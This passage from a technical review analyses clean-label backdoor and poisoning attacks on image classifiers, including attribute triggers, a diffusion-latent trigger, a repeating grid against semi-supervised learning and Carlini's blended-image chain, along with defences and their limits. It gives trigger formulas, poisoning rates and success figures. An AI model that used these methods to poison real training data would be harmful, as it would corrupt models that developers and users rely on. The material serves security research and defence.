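Strengthening the trigger helped only one of the attacks, WaNet. Its success rate rose from 1.44% to 60.02% at four times the lowest strength tested, but the warping became noticeable. ISSBA reached only 1.48% even when the study multiplied its pattern by eight. A model can therefore learn some varying triggers from correctly labeled data, but at a strength that a person might notice.

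### Meaningful attributes

The study solves this by changing an attribute that people see as part of the picture's content. A purple hairstyle changes many pixels substantially, and differently in each photograph, but the result still looks like a person. Unlike the Narcissus pattern, the attribute does not have to resemble the target class. It should be rare in the rest of the data, because the network would learn to ignore purple hair if it also appeared on people with other labels.

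For faces, the study used photographs of 20 people and gave one of them a tall purple hairstyle in 320 of 400 training images. For the 100 ImageNet classes, it repainted 400 of the target class's 500 images in an oil-painting style. The last column shows, for comparison, an earlier clean-label attack that uses a faint fixed pattern, computed to push images of any class towards the target.

| Data | Network | Attribute trigger | Faint fixed pattern |
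|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-16 | 78.15% | 46.40% |
| Faces | ResNet-18 | 80.60% | 55.90% |
| ImageNet classes | VGG-16 | 66.44% | 16.28% |
| ImageNet classes | ResNet-18 | 59.28% | 19.06% |

Other hairstyles gave 74% to 87%, and other painting styles 56% to 64%, so the result does not depend on one particular hairstyle or painting style. Clean accuracy on faces fell by less than two points. On the ImageNet classes it rose slightly, perhaps because the repainted images acted as extra data augmentation.

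The attack needs far more poisoned images than Narcissus, although the study does not compare the two directly. It is also hard to detect by checking labels, since each one is correct, but someone who looks through the whole class will find that most of its images are oil paintings, or that one person nearly always has purple hair. The study assumes that the dataset's users do not know what that person normally looks like.

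Attribute triggers resist some treatments that remove faint patterns. Passing test images of faces through an autoencoder reduced the attack's success rate only from 80.60% to 68.55%. But mode connectivity repair, which searches for a better model along a path between two versions of the poisoned one, reduced it to 17.60% without any loss of accuracy.

### Triggers in generated images

Generative models can also enlarge a small set of photographs with synthetic variations, a practice called generative data augmentation. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on such collections in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. They used six small datasets and generated four new images from each original with a method based on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They added the trigger to 20% of the target class.

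The first tests added existing triggers to the generated images. Narcissus had an average success rate of 18.35%, compared with 25.31% on the original photographs alone. Nearly all of this decline came from two datasets. Success fell from 19.53% to 0.26% on Caltech-101, a set of 102 object categories, and from 32.44% to 11.15% on photographs of pets. On the other four datasets it changed by less than three points. The average for COMBAT, an attack that trains a network to generate its triggers, fell further, from 22.70% to 7.86%. The trigger never passes through the generator in these tests, so they measure how well generated images work as carriers but not whether a trigger survives generation.

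Even without generated images, Narcissus succeeded only 6.93% of the time on a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 photographs per class. Xiang and colleagues used 20 poisoned images, close to the 25 in the original experiment. They used a strength of 8, doubled at test time, and a different target class. The gap from the original 97.36% is another sign that the earlier result depends on favourable conditions.

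To explain the decline, Xiang and colleagues measured how confident a clean model remains in the correct class after they add the trigger to a target-class image. A theorem they adopt gives a stronger guarantee for the attack when this confidence is low, much as Turner and colleagues would expect. On a ten-class ImageNet subset, this confidence averaged 0.33 for original images and 0.45 for generated ones. For pets, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, although the attacks weakened considerably. Narcissus also fits the explanation poorly, since it searches for a pattern that raises this confidence, but a weaker guarantee does not mean that an attack must fail.

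Their own attack, InvLBA, places the trigger inside the generator. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation of the image, called a latent, to which it adds noise before removing the noise step by step. Partway through, InvLBA changes the latent z to

$$z' = (1+w)\,z + b$$

and lets the generator finish the image. The attacker computes w and b in advance so that a substitute classifier assigns the resulting images to the target class, and limits the size of the change. Every poisoned image gets the same w and b, but the visible result depends on the image, because the remaining steps build on its content. The trigger is thus fixed where the attacker applies it and variable in the pixels.

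InvLBA succeeded 71.74% of the time on average, ranging from 39.91% on a dataset of 196 car models to 98.27% on the small CIFAR-10. Twenty people who tried to pick out the poisoned image from groups of five did no better than chance. When a defence treated the data with a second generative model, a diffusion model, success on CIFAR-10 fell only to 78.28%. Bhat and colleagues had nearly eliminated Narcissus with a similar treatment, but on a much larger dataset and with half the share of the target class poisoned.

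To activate this backdoor, the attacker also has to pass each test image through the generator. The attacker chose w and b to make images of every class look like the target class to a classifier, so some of the regenerated images might mislead even a model trained on clean data. Xiang and colleagues don't report a success rate for an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success comes from the poisoning.

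## The repeating grid trigger in semi-supervised learning

The label-consistent and Narcissus attacks rely on labels that stay fixed throughout training. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried these and two other attacks on unlabelled images, and none worked well. From these failures they inferred that an attack on semi-supervised learning needs carriers from the target class, a trigger that spans the whole image, and a repeating pattern that withstands noise. They then built an attack with these properties, using a faint grid as the trigger, and presented it at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023.

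The attacker can add images to the unlabelled set, but cannot see the labelled images and does not know the victim's network. In the paper's introduction, the attacker does not know the training algorithm either, but in its formal description the attacker has full knowledge of it. This matters because the strength of the grid in the experiments varies between algorithms. The paper also assumes that the attacker has no images from the victim's data distribution, yet the experiments added the grid to images from the benchmark's own target class.

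### How the algorithms label images

FixMatch gives an unlabelled image a single pseudo-label once the model is confident enough. Shejwalkar and colleagues also attacked four related algorithms.

MixMatch makes several weakly augmented copies of an image, averages the model's predictions for them and then sharpens the average. In the notation of Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Privacy Examination against Semi-Supervised Learning*, slightly adapted, these two steps are

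$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(\alpha_k(u)), \qquad \hat{q}_i = \frac{\bar{q}_i^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar{q}_j^{\,1/T}}$$

Here u is the image, α_k(u) is its k-th augmented copy, f gives the model's predicted probabilities, and T is a setting called the temperature. With T = 0.5, average probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The result is a soft label, which still gives every class some probability. MixMatch then blends random pairs of images and their labels, a step called mixup, so a trigger often reaches the network at reduced strength.

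ReMixMatch takes the soft label from a weakly augmented copy and trains the model to predict it for strongly augmented ones. It also adjusts the label using a running average of the model's recent predictions. This adjustment, called distribution alignment, stops any one class from dominating.

UDA (unsupervised data augmentation) trains the model to make consistent predictions for an image and a strongly augmented copy. RandAugment makes the copy by applying a few changes picked at random from a large set. FlexMatch works like FixMatch but adjusts a separate confidence threshold for each class during training, according to how well the model has learned that class.

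### Three kinds of failure

Yan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DeHiB*, proposed an attack in which the victim's model, rather than the attacker, assigns the wrong labels. The attack adds adversarial perturbations to images from several classes so that a model trained on the labelled data assigns them all to the target class. It then adds a fixed trigger to each image. If the victim's model makes the same mistake, each image gets the target class as its pseudo-label and acts like a dirty-label example. Yan and colleagues reported that the attack was effective in experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

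Shejwalkar and colleagues reran DeHiB on CIFAR-10 in two versions. The attacker had the victim's labelled images in one version and a random sample of the same size from the whole dataset in the other. The table shows the success rates of both versions and of three clean-label attacks, each with 100 poisoned images.

| Attack | MixMatch | ReMixMatch | UDA | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
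| DeHiB with the victim's labelled data | 22.0% | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.8% | 16.9% |
| DeHiB without it | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Small patch | 9.1% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Label-consistent | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Narcissus | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute DeHiB's failure to augmentation, which disrupts the perturbation. In their examples, perturbed images of an airplane, a car and a bird all got the pseudo-label "horse", the target class, until a random crop changed their pseudo-labels to "ship", "cat" and "cat". The trigger then appears with several different labels, so it does not help the network predict any of them. They conclude that the images carrying the trigger should come from the target class, because a horse's natural features produce the pseudo-label "horse" more reliably.

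Both versions of DeHiB went through the same training, so the gap between them came from the attacker's labelled data, not augmentation. Success fell from 22.0% to 1.0% even with MixMatch, which had 4,000 labelled images. The gap therefore isn't just a result of FixMatch having only 100, which may be too few to build a good substitute for the victim's model.

The rerun is also a harsher test than the original. Shejwalkar and colleagues give DeHiB's usual poisoning rate as 10%, 50 times the rate in the table, although they add that even at 10% it had negligible success without the victim's labelled data. Feng and Li (2023) also note, in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, that DeHiB assumes the victim trains a model on the labelled images before adding the unlabelled ones, whereas algorithms such as FixMatch use both from the start.

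The small-patch attack put four fully bright squares on pictures of horses. The pseudo-labels were right, and in the published examples the model labelled the pictures "horse" both before and after cropping. The attack failed instead because strong augmentation often removed the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore proposed that the trigger should span the whole image.

Suppose strong augmentation blanks out a 16×16 square in a 32×32 image. This removes 256 of the 1,024 pixels, so a pattern that covers the whole image always keeps 75% of its area, but a small patch can disappear completely. Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024) estimate this risk in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* by counting the positions in which the blanked square covers enough of the patch to disable it. If the square must lie wholly inside the image, it has 17 × 17 = 289 possible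 positions, and in 196 of them (68%) it completely covers a 3×3 patch in the centre.

This explanation is weaker for triggers near the edge of the image. Only one of the 289 positions covers a 3×3 patch in the extreme corner, and none covers all four copies of Turner and colleagues' four-corner trigger. Recolouring, distortion and shifting probably damage triggers near the edge more than covering does.

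Narcissus and label-consistent poisoning had the lowest success rates of the clean-label attacks. The Narcissus pattern covers the whole image, so blanking cannot remove it entirely, but images of horses that carried the pattern received the pseudo-labels "deer", "cat" and "bird" after a random crop. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that computed perturbations are sensitive to noise, so even weak augmentation can spoil them. They add that cropping removes parts of a pattern that appear nowhere else in the image. They concluded that a trigger pattern should resist noise and repeat, so that any surviving part can still plant the backdoor.

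Label-consistent poisoning perturbs an image of a horse, for example, so that it looks like something else to a network. This helps the attack only if the image is still labeled "horse". In semi-supervised learning, the network can instead label the image as whatever it now resembles.

The failure of Narcissus is harder to understand. Its pattern should make a horse easier to recognise as a horse, and if cropping ruins the pattern, the horse's natural features remain. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not explain why a damaged pattern would produce a wrong pseudo-label instead of having no effect. They used the pattern at a strength of 32, so it may act as strong noise on a model that has learned from very few labelled images.

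### The grid and its results

The new trigger is a regular grid of slightly brightened pixels that covers the whole image. Its three parameters are the increase in brightness, the width of each bright group and the gap between groups. The attacker adds the same grid to every carrier and later to every test image. Unlike Narcissus, the grid requires no substitute model or optimisation.

The trigger strength ranged from 10 to 40. Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned about 0.2% of the training data, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where they used half that rate. They give the 0.2% as 100 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 150 for SVHN and 200 for STL-10. The table shows median success rates over five runs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and three for STL-10. The CIFAR-100 results come from single runs and exclude UDA and FlexMatch because training took too long.

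| Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not tested |

The grid did much better than the earlier attacks in every pairing of dataset and algorithm. Narcissus never exceeded 1.5% in this larger comparison, and the small patch reached at most 30.1%, for MixMatch on CIFAR-100. The grid exceeded 80% in 14 of the 18 pairs, although the paper's discussion of these results claims it did so "in all the cases". The introduction more accurately lists two exceptions each for SVHN and STL-10.

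The four weak results have no obvious common cause. Both weak results on SVHN came from the algorithms with the lowest accuracy there without an attack, about 85% and 88%, compared with 94% or more for the others. This would fit an attack that depends on good pseudo-labels, but those two models still recognised the target class about 96% of the time. On STL-10, UDA had the lowest accuracy on the target class, 77.5%, while FlexMatch had 88.8%, higher than MixMatch or FixMatch.

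On CIFAR-100, FixMatch learned a grid with a strength of only 10, half the strength used against it on CIFAR-10. But the fainter trigger appeared in ten times as large a share of the target class, so the two results should be compared with caution.

The attack did little harm to clean accuracy, which fell by at most 1.5 points overall and by at most 3 points on the target class. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy even rose, from 91.1% to 93.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that the grid helped the model learn the target class, but accuracy on that class, which makes up only a tenth of the test images, rose by just 0.1 points. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation.

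Existing defences did not remove the backdoor reliably. The most effective on CIFAR-10 was neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean labelled images and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. It reduced the attack's success rate against FixMatch from 88.1% to 64.0%, but also lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. A fine, regular pattern may be easier to remove from the images before training, for example by blurring them, as in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025).

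### When the backdoor forms

Shejwalkar and colleagues expected the model to first give the poisoned images correct pseudo-labels and then learn the trigger. The grid should be easier to learn than the horses because it is the same in every poisoned image, while the horses vary in pose, colour and background.

The researchers tracked FixMatch over 200,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, with "horse" as the target class. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes from 0 to 9, with horse as 7, and they plotted the average class number of the pseudo-labels given to poisoned images. The attack success rate rose as this average approached 7, with some delay. The measure is crude, because equal numbers of frogs (6) and ships (8) would also average 7. For ReMixMatch, they used a better measure, the model's average confidence that the poisoned images are horses. This confidence was low at first, which they attribute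 to distribution alignment, and the backdoor formed after it had risen.

The order of events supports the explanation but does not prove it, because many things improve together as a model trains. A stronger test would change the pseudo-labels of the poisoned images without changing the images themselves.

After the attack, FixMatch still recognised 97.6% of clean horses, so it had learned their natural features as well as the grid. This gives little support to the stronger claim that the model learns the grid instead of those features. A defence called anti-backdoor learning looks for training examples whose loss falls unusually quickly, on the assumption that a trigger is easier to learn than natural features. It failed here because the loss on poisoned unlabelled images stayed about the same as on clean ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that strong augmentation keeps the loss high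 for both. If so, the grid was useful enough to create a backdoor but did not make the poisoned images noticeably easier to classify under augmentation.

### The same triggers with fixed labels

In semi-supervised learning, a trigger can fail because augmentation damages it or because the images carrying it get the wrong pseudo-labels. Supervised training doesn't use pseudo-labels, so to isolate the effect of augmentation, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the small patch, Narcissus and the grid in supervised training, with and without RandAugment.

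| Trigger | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with RandAugment | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 83.4% | 0.0% | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 92.1% |
| Grid | 99.8% | 88.9% | 96.8% | 80.2% |

The patch failed completely under strong augmentation even with correct labels, and even though the researchers poisoned 5% of the training set instead of the 0.2% they used for the others. This is good evidence that augmentation damages the patch itself. (On CIFAR-100, 5% would be 2,500 images, five times the size of the target class, so that run cannot have been an ordinary clean-label attack.)

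When the labels were fixed, Narcissus survived strong augmentation better than the grid did. This casts doubt on the idea that Narcissus fails in semi-supervised learning because augmentation crops or covers a pattern that does not repeat, since the same kind of damage hardly mattered with fixed labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that Narcissus fails because its carriers don't get the right pseudo-labels.

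The comparison therefore changes the meaning of the third proposed property, since a pattern may not need to repeat for a network to learn it under strong augmentation. In semi-supervised learning, it seems to matter more that the pattern leaves the carrier recognisable, so that the model gives the carrier the target class as its pseudo-label. A faint, regular grid may succeed partly because it interferes little with the picture.

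One of the researchers' failed variants supports this reading. They combined the Narcissus pattern with the grid, hoping that Narcissus would make the model more confident in the target class and that the grid would then plant the backdoor. The combination failed because the carriers did not get the right pseudo-labels, even under weak augmentation. These images contained the repeating grid, so having the grid was not sufficient for the attack to work.

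### Effects of the target class and the number of poisoned images

Shejwalkar and colleagues then shortened FixMatch's training to 50,000 steps and attacked each CIFAR-10 class in turn. The success rate exceeded 60% for most classes but was lower for birds and cats, which the model recognised only 72% and 65% of the time. When a model has trouble recognising birds, fewer of the poisoned birds receive the pseudo-label "bird". The pattern was similar on SVHN and with ReMixMatch.

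Frogs and ships were exceptions, because the model recognised both classes well but the attack succeeded only about 65% of the time. The researchers suspect that these classes are so easy to recognise that the trigger does little to help the model classify them. Easy carriers cause a similar problem in supervised clean-label poisoning. This suggests that success is highest when a class is easy enough to get correct pseudo-labels but hard enough that the trigger still helps. The researchers did not test this directly, and their main CIFAR-10 experiments used only horses.

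The attack also worked best at intermediate poisoning rates. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and found that success exceeded 60% between 0.2% and 0.4%, but the attack was relatively ineffective at both ends of the range. At the low end, nearly all the poisoned images received the right pseudo-label, but there were not enough of them to plant the backdoor. When there were too many, some received other labels, so the trigger no longer predicted a single class.

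It is unclear how general the decline at high rates is, because Feng and Li poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a different trigger and reached 97.12% against FixMatch. The explanation is also incomplete, because adding more poisoned horses does not make any one of them harder to recognise. The extra images would have to affect labelling indirectly, for example by changing how the model learns the class as a whole.

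More labelled data did not consistently help or hinder the attack. As Shejwalkar and colleagues increased the number of labelled images from 50 to 500, the attack's success fell and then rose on CIFAR-10, but rose and then fell on SVHN. They did not explain these patterns.

ReMixMatch was generally harder to attack than FixMatch on CIFAR-10, which the researchers attribute to mixup. Blending a poisoned image equally with a clean one, for example, would halve the strength of the grid. But MixMatch also uses mixup, and a grid of the same strength succeeded against it 96.8% of the time. MixMatch had 40 times as many labelled images in that experiment, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from mixup and how much from better pseudo-labels.

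### Other variants that did not help

Two more variants changed the set of poisoned images but kept a grid as the trigger. In one, the researchers used fewer distinct images and added several copies of each, keeping the total share of poisoned images at 0.2%. This raised attack success on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 84.3% for UDA and from 87.9% to 89.1% for FlexMatch. The benefit depended heavily on the number of copies, so they did not adopt the method.

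The other variant adapted an earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini, which spreads a label gradually through a series of blended images. Starting from a horse s and a strong grid T, the researchers produced ten blends of the clean horse and the same horse with the grid:

$$p = \beta s + (1-\beta)(s + T) = s + (1-\beta)\,T$$

The researchers blended the grid into images of ten horses at ten different strengths, making 100 images in all. They hoped that the model would label the faintest version of each horse correctly and then carry that label over to the stronger ones. The images received the right pseudo-labels, but the attack's success rate was not high. The researchers suspect that many of the blends contributed little to learning the trigger. Having only ten different horses may also have limited the attack.

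This result shows that correct pseudo-labels are not sufficient for a backdoor. The small patch is further evidence, since the attack failed even though the patch's carriers were labelled correctly.

### Testing the three properties separately

To isolate one property, an experiment would have to change only that property. The comparisons behind the three proposals changed several things at once. DeHiB differs from the grid in its carriers, perturbation and trigger. The small patch differs from the grid in size, strength and shape, and Narcissus differs in how its pattern is computed and whether it repeats.

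Feng and Li provide the missing test of whether the carriers' class matters. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and 500 poisoned ones, using "ship" as the target class. The attack succeeded 97.12% of the time when all the carriers were ships, but only 8.79% of the time when the same method was used to poison images from different classes. They also switched an existing patch attack, DeNeB, from mixed carriers to target-class carriers, which raised its success rate from 8–9% to 19–30%, depending on the algorithm. Of the three properties, using target-class carriers therefore has the strongest support.

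Shejwalkar and colleagues report no comparable test that isolates the trigger's size, such as restricting the grid to part of the image at the same strength. Their supervised comparison shows that one small patch fails under strong augmentation, but it doesn't establish that a trigger must cover the whole image. Feng and Li's results suggest that it doesn't have to. Patches of 8×8 pixels, a sixteenth of the image, succeeded between 19% and 69% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 500 target-class carriers, though they worked worst against FixMatch.

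The closest test of repetition used three other patterns that cover the whole image: a ramp, a wave and a set of circles. Shejwalkar and colleagues say all three failed because they do not repeat, but they give no success rates. In the caption, they call the ramp and the wave "somewhat repetitive", so only the circles are a clear example of a pattern that does not repeat. They also did not measure resistance to noise separately from repetition.

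Feng and Li's trigger is direct evidence against the need for a repeating pattern. A neural network computes a different faint pattern for each image, with a strength of about 25, and Feng and Li themselves compare these patterns to adversarial perturbations. They trained the network on a substitute model to minimise

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{target}}, t) - \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{poisoned}}, t)\big\|^2$$

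Here t is the target class, L is the loss and θ is the set of the substitute model's parameters. The two gradients show how training on a clean target-class image and on a poisoned image would change the model, and the attack is designed to make those changes similar. The same method achieved only 8.79% when the carriers came from mixed classes, so the patterns do not simply fool the finished model.

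This attack used five times as many poisoned images as the grid attack and, for FixMatch, 40 times as many labelled images. More labelled data should make pseudo-labels more reliable, which could help a pattern that would otherwise disrupt them. The extra labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Narcissus still failed against MixMatch with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Testing Narcissus, the grid and Feng and Li's patterns with the same algorithm and the same numbers of labelled and poisoned images would show how much the results depend on the pattern itself.

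## Pseudo-labels and the difficulty of the poisoned images

An attack on unlabelled images depends on the labels the model assigns them during training. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can steer those labels without a backdoor trigger. The attack shows how a label spreads from one unlabelled image to another.

### A chain of blended images

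Carlini's attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, for example to label a certain photograph of a truck "bird". Adding the photograph to the unlabelled data would not help, because the model would most likely label it "truck". The attacker therefore also takes a picture of a bird from the victim's labelled set and adds a series of blends between the two:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

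Here x′ is the bird, x* is the truck, and α rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. The model learns the bird's label early because a person supplied it. Networks usually make similar predictions for similar images, so the first blend, which looks almost the same as the bird, soon gets the label "bird" with high confidence. The model then trains on that pseudo-label and becomes more confident that the next blend is a bird. If this continues to the end of the chain, the truck gets the label "bird".

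Carlini checked this explanation by recording the model's predictions throughout one run of FixMatch on CIFAR-10. At first, the model gave every image in the chain about a 10% probability of belonging to the desired class, which is chance level. It recognised the labelled image after ten epochs, or rounds of training, and the label then spread along the chain, reaching the far end at epoch 80.

The attack on FixMatch succeeded in seven of eight trials with 0.1% of the unlabelled images poisoned, or about 50 images on CIFAR-10. With 0.5% poisoned, it succeeded in all eight trials against each of FixMatch, MixMatch and UDA. These figures are not comparable with a backdoor's success rate, because each trial targets a single image, while a backdoor has to work on thousands of test images the attacker has never seen.

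The spacing of the blends matters when there are few of them. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, evenly spaced blends succeeded in four of eight trials, and blends placed somewhat more densely near the labelled image succeeded in seven. When Carlini placed most of them near the labelled image, the label typically spread about 90% of the way and stopped, and all eight trials failed. In some attacks the label stopped partway for no clear reason, and the pseudo-labels no longer changed after a certain point in training.

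The chain also needs a reliable label at its start. When Carlini began with a picture from outside the labelled set, both ends of the chain received the same label, but that label was usually wrong for both pictures. A blended image in the middle had exceeded the confidence threshold by chance, and its label had spread in both directions. Linking the starting picture to additional images made the desired label more likely, but only about half the attacks produced it, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Poisoned images that the model cannot clearly recognise may therefore receive almost any label, and that label then affects the images around them.

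Carlini's defence also supports this explanation. It compares how the model's predictions for different unlabelled images change from one epoch to the next. When the prediction for one image in the chain changes, the prediction for another tends to change in the same way an epoch later, whereas the prediction for an ordinary photograph depends on many other images at once. When the attack had succeeded, this measure separated every poisoned image from the clean ones, but the defender then had to retrain the model without them.

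### What makes a model vulnerable to the chain

More accurate algorithms were more vulnerable. The chain succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, but rarely against four older algorithms that were roughly 60% accurate. Carlini then trained the three newer algorithms for fewer steps with a smaller network, which cut their accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and found that attack success clearly rose with accuracy. He proposed that better algorithms are more vulnerable because they extract more information from unlabelled images, including poisoned ones.

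This relationship holds between algorithms, but not when a model is given more labelled data. On CIFAR-10, attacks on MixMatch succeeded in five of eight trials with 40 labelled images and in one of eight with 4,000, while attacks on FixMatch succeeded in seven of eight at every label count. A model with more labelled data relies less on its own predicted labels. Each setting had only eight trials, but a single FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours on a GPU.

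The success of Carlini's attack also depended heavily on the desired class. In 1,600 shorter runs, it succeeded about 85% of the time when the desired label was "bird" or "cat", but only 25% when it was "horse". With the grid trigger of Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, birds and cats were among the harder target classes. The results may differ because Carlini's chain has to carry a label beyond its own class, which may be easier when the model separates that class poorly from others. A backdoor with target-class carriers needs the model to recognise the class well. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the difference is a reason not to apply Carlini's results directly to backdoors.

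### Why the chain did not become a backdoor

*Supplementary material for The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2023) describes a failed attempt to turn Carlini's chain of blended images into a backdoor by blending a grid into pictures of horses at ten strengths. A comparison with Carlini's attack suggests why it failed. In the original chain, the blends carry a label from a bird to a truck, which would not otherwise receive it. In the adapted version, every image is already a horse, and its natural features are enough to produce the label "horse". The attack therefore did not need a chain to spread the label, and using one left many images with only a faint grid. If the ten strengths were evenly spaced, the average grid was half as strong as the strongest one.

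The trigger also has to be useful for predicting the poisoned images' labels. An attacker can achieve this by making the images harder to recognise, but the model may then fail to give them the correct pseudo-labels.

### Harder carriers, up to a point

Connor and Emanuele studied this trade-off with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, using 250 labelled images and 500 poisoned ones (1% of the training set). They used the four-corner trigger of Turner and colleagues, which survives flips and small shifts, and applied adversarial perturbations of different sizes to the poisoned images. For comparison, they also ran the attack in supervised training, where the labels are fixed.

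Without any perturbation, the attack succeeded 73.7% of the time against FixMatch and 32.9% of the time against supervised training. With a moderate perturbation, which changed pixel values by up to 8 out of 255, the rates rose to 93.6% and 82.6%. With a strong perturbation, of up to 32 out of 255, the attack on FixMatch failed.

The result for unaltered carriers is surprising because the attacker has less control in semi-supervised learning. An ordinary picture of a horse may already be fairly difficult for FixMatch, however, because FixMatch has only 25 labelled images per class (if evenly divided) and trains on strongly distorted versions of the unlabelled ones. Both make natural features harder to use.

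Perturbation cut the share of triggered images on which the attack failed by about three quarters in both cases, from 67.1% to 17.4% in supervised training and from 26.3% to 6.4% with FixMatch. The success rate rose by about 50 points in supervised training and only 20 points with FixMatch, but success against FixMatch started much closer to 100%. The comparison therefore gives no clear evidence that a moderate perturbation helps less in semi-supervised learning or when the carriers are already difficult.

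Larger perturbations strengthened Turner and colleagues' supervised attack, where the labels were fixed, but in FixMatch they can make the attack fail by preventing a horse image from getting its correct pseudo-label. The best image to carry the trigger is therefore one that is hard to classify but that the model still assigns to the target class.

Label-consistent poisoning failed in the experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues, but Connor and Emanuele's results show that adversarial perturbations can help attacks on semi-supervised learning. An attack may fail because the perturbation is too strong or because there are too few poisoned images, so the earlier failure does not rule out the method.

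### Why success rises suddenly

The success rate of Connor and Emanuele's attack stayed low for a while during training and then rose sharply. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* describes a similar jump, within the first 5,000 training steps, for backdoor attacks on semi-supervised learning.

Connor and Emanuele attribute the rise to the pseudo-labels that the poisoned images receive. Some images receive the target class with high confidence, and these start the backdoor by giving the model examples that pair the trigger with the target class. Other images are hard for the model to classify from their natural features. Once the model has begun to associate the trigger with the target class, these images strengthen the association because the trigger helps to classify them. But if too many poisoned images receive other labels, the trigger no longer predicts any one class, and the model learns to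 ignore it.

A simple calculation shows how this could produce a sudden change. Suppose the model gives a poisoned image a probability p for "horse" from its natural features alone, and that the trigger adds an amount t to the logarithm of the odds. The new probability p′ then satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + t$$

At the start of training, t is zero because the model has not learned the trigger. An image with a probability of 0.97 already passes FixMatch's usual threshold of 0.95, so the model trains on it as a horse and t begins to grow. An image with a probability of 0.90 passes once t reaches 0.75, and one with 0.60 passes once t reaches 2.54. Each image that passes adds to the training signal that increases t, and a larger t helps more images pass, so t can grow slowly at first and then faster.

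The same feedback can work against the attacker. If the model confidently labels a perturbed horse "deer", it trains on the trigger together with "deer". This lowers t, so fewer uncertain images reach the threshold as horses. Whether the backdoor forms may depend on which effect is stronger early in training, and a small change in the carriers could decide the outcome. Real networks are more complicated, since a trigger's effect varies between images and the natural features are still changing. But the calculation shows why success need not vary smoothly with the size of the perturbation or the number of poisoned images.

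If some runs pass the tipping point and others do not, an average success rate of 73.7% could come from a mix of runs near 100% and runs near zero, rather than from a backdoor that works on about three quarters of the test images in every run.

### Separating the roles of the carriers

A single perturbation size makes all the carriers harder at once, so it cannot show which images start the backdoor and which strengthen it. Connor and Emanuele therefore mixed, in varying proportions, carriers that the model would readily assign to the target class and carriers meant to confuse it.

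According to the paper, recognisable images receive the correct pseudo-labels that confusing images lack, while confusing images make the model more likely to rely on the trigger. An attack can therefore include images that would be useless alone, provided that enough others have already linked the trigger to the target class. If the share of confusing images is too large, their wrong pseudo-labels outweigh this benefit. The exact balance is less certain than the general pattern, partly because one of the mixing values differs between the paper's text and a figure caption (0.4 in one, 0.6 in the other).

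The mixtures also show that the average difficulty of the poisoned images does not fully describe an attack. A set of moderately difficult images could have the same average as a mix of easy and very difficult ones but produce different pseudo-labels. *Exploring Vulnerabilities of Semi-Supervised Learning to Simple Backdoor Attacks* (Connor and Emanuele, 2023), a workshop version of the study, reports a highest average success rate of 96.9%.

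Defences provide a test from the opposite direction. One part of the defence in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* blends unlabelled images with labelled ones, and their labels in the same proportion, always giving the labelled image at least half the weight. If an unlabelled picture of a horse carries the trigger, blending it with a labelled bird produces an image with a fainter trigger and a label that is mostly "bird". Over many such blends, the trigger appears with every class.

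On its own, this step reduced the grid trigger's success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 26.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%. Such a large drop would be expected if a model learns from mixed labels to ignore a trigger. On CIFAR-100 the success rate fell less, from 91.8% to 53.8%. The paper suggests that with more classes, the trigger still appears far more often with the target class than with any other. But blending also weakens the trigger itself, so the labels may not explain the whole effect.

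Another part of the defence leaves the images unchanged but trains the model to predict which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to, instead of assigning the image a single pseudo-label. Learning that a trigger rules out nine classes should be harder than learning that it indicates one. This step alone reduced the grid attack's success to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell to 86.4%. This supports the view that the backdoor depends on pseudo-labels, though the model also learned less from the clean images, which could itself have weakened the backdoor.

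### How much of the image the trigger must cover

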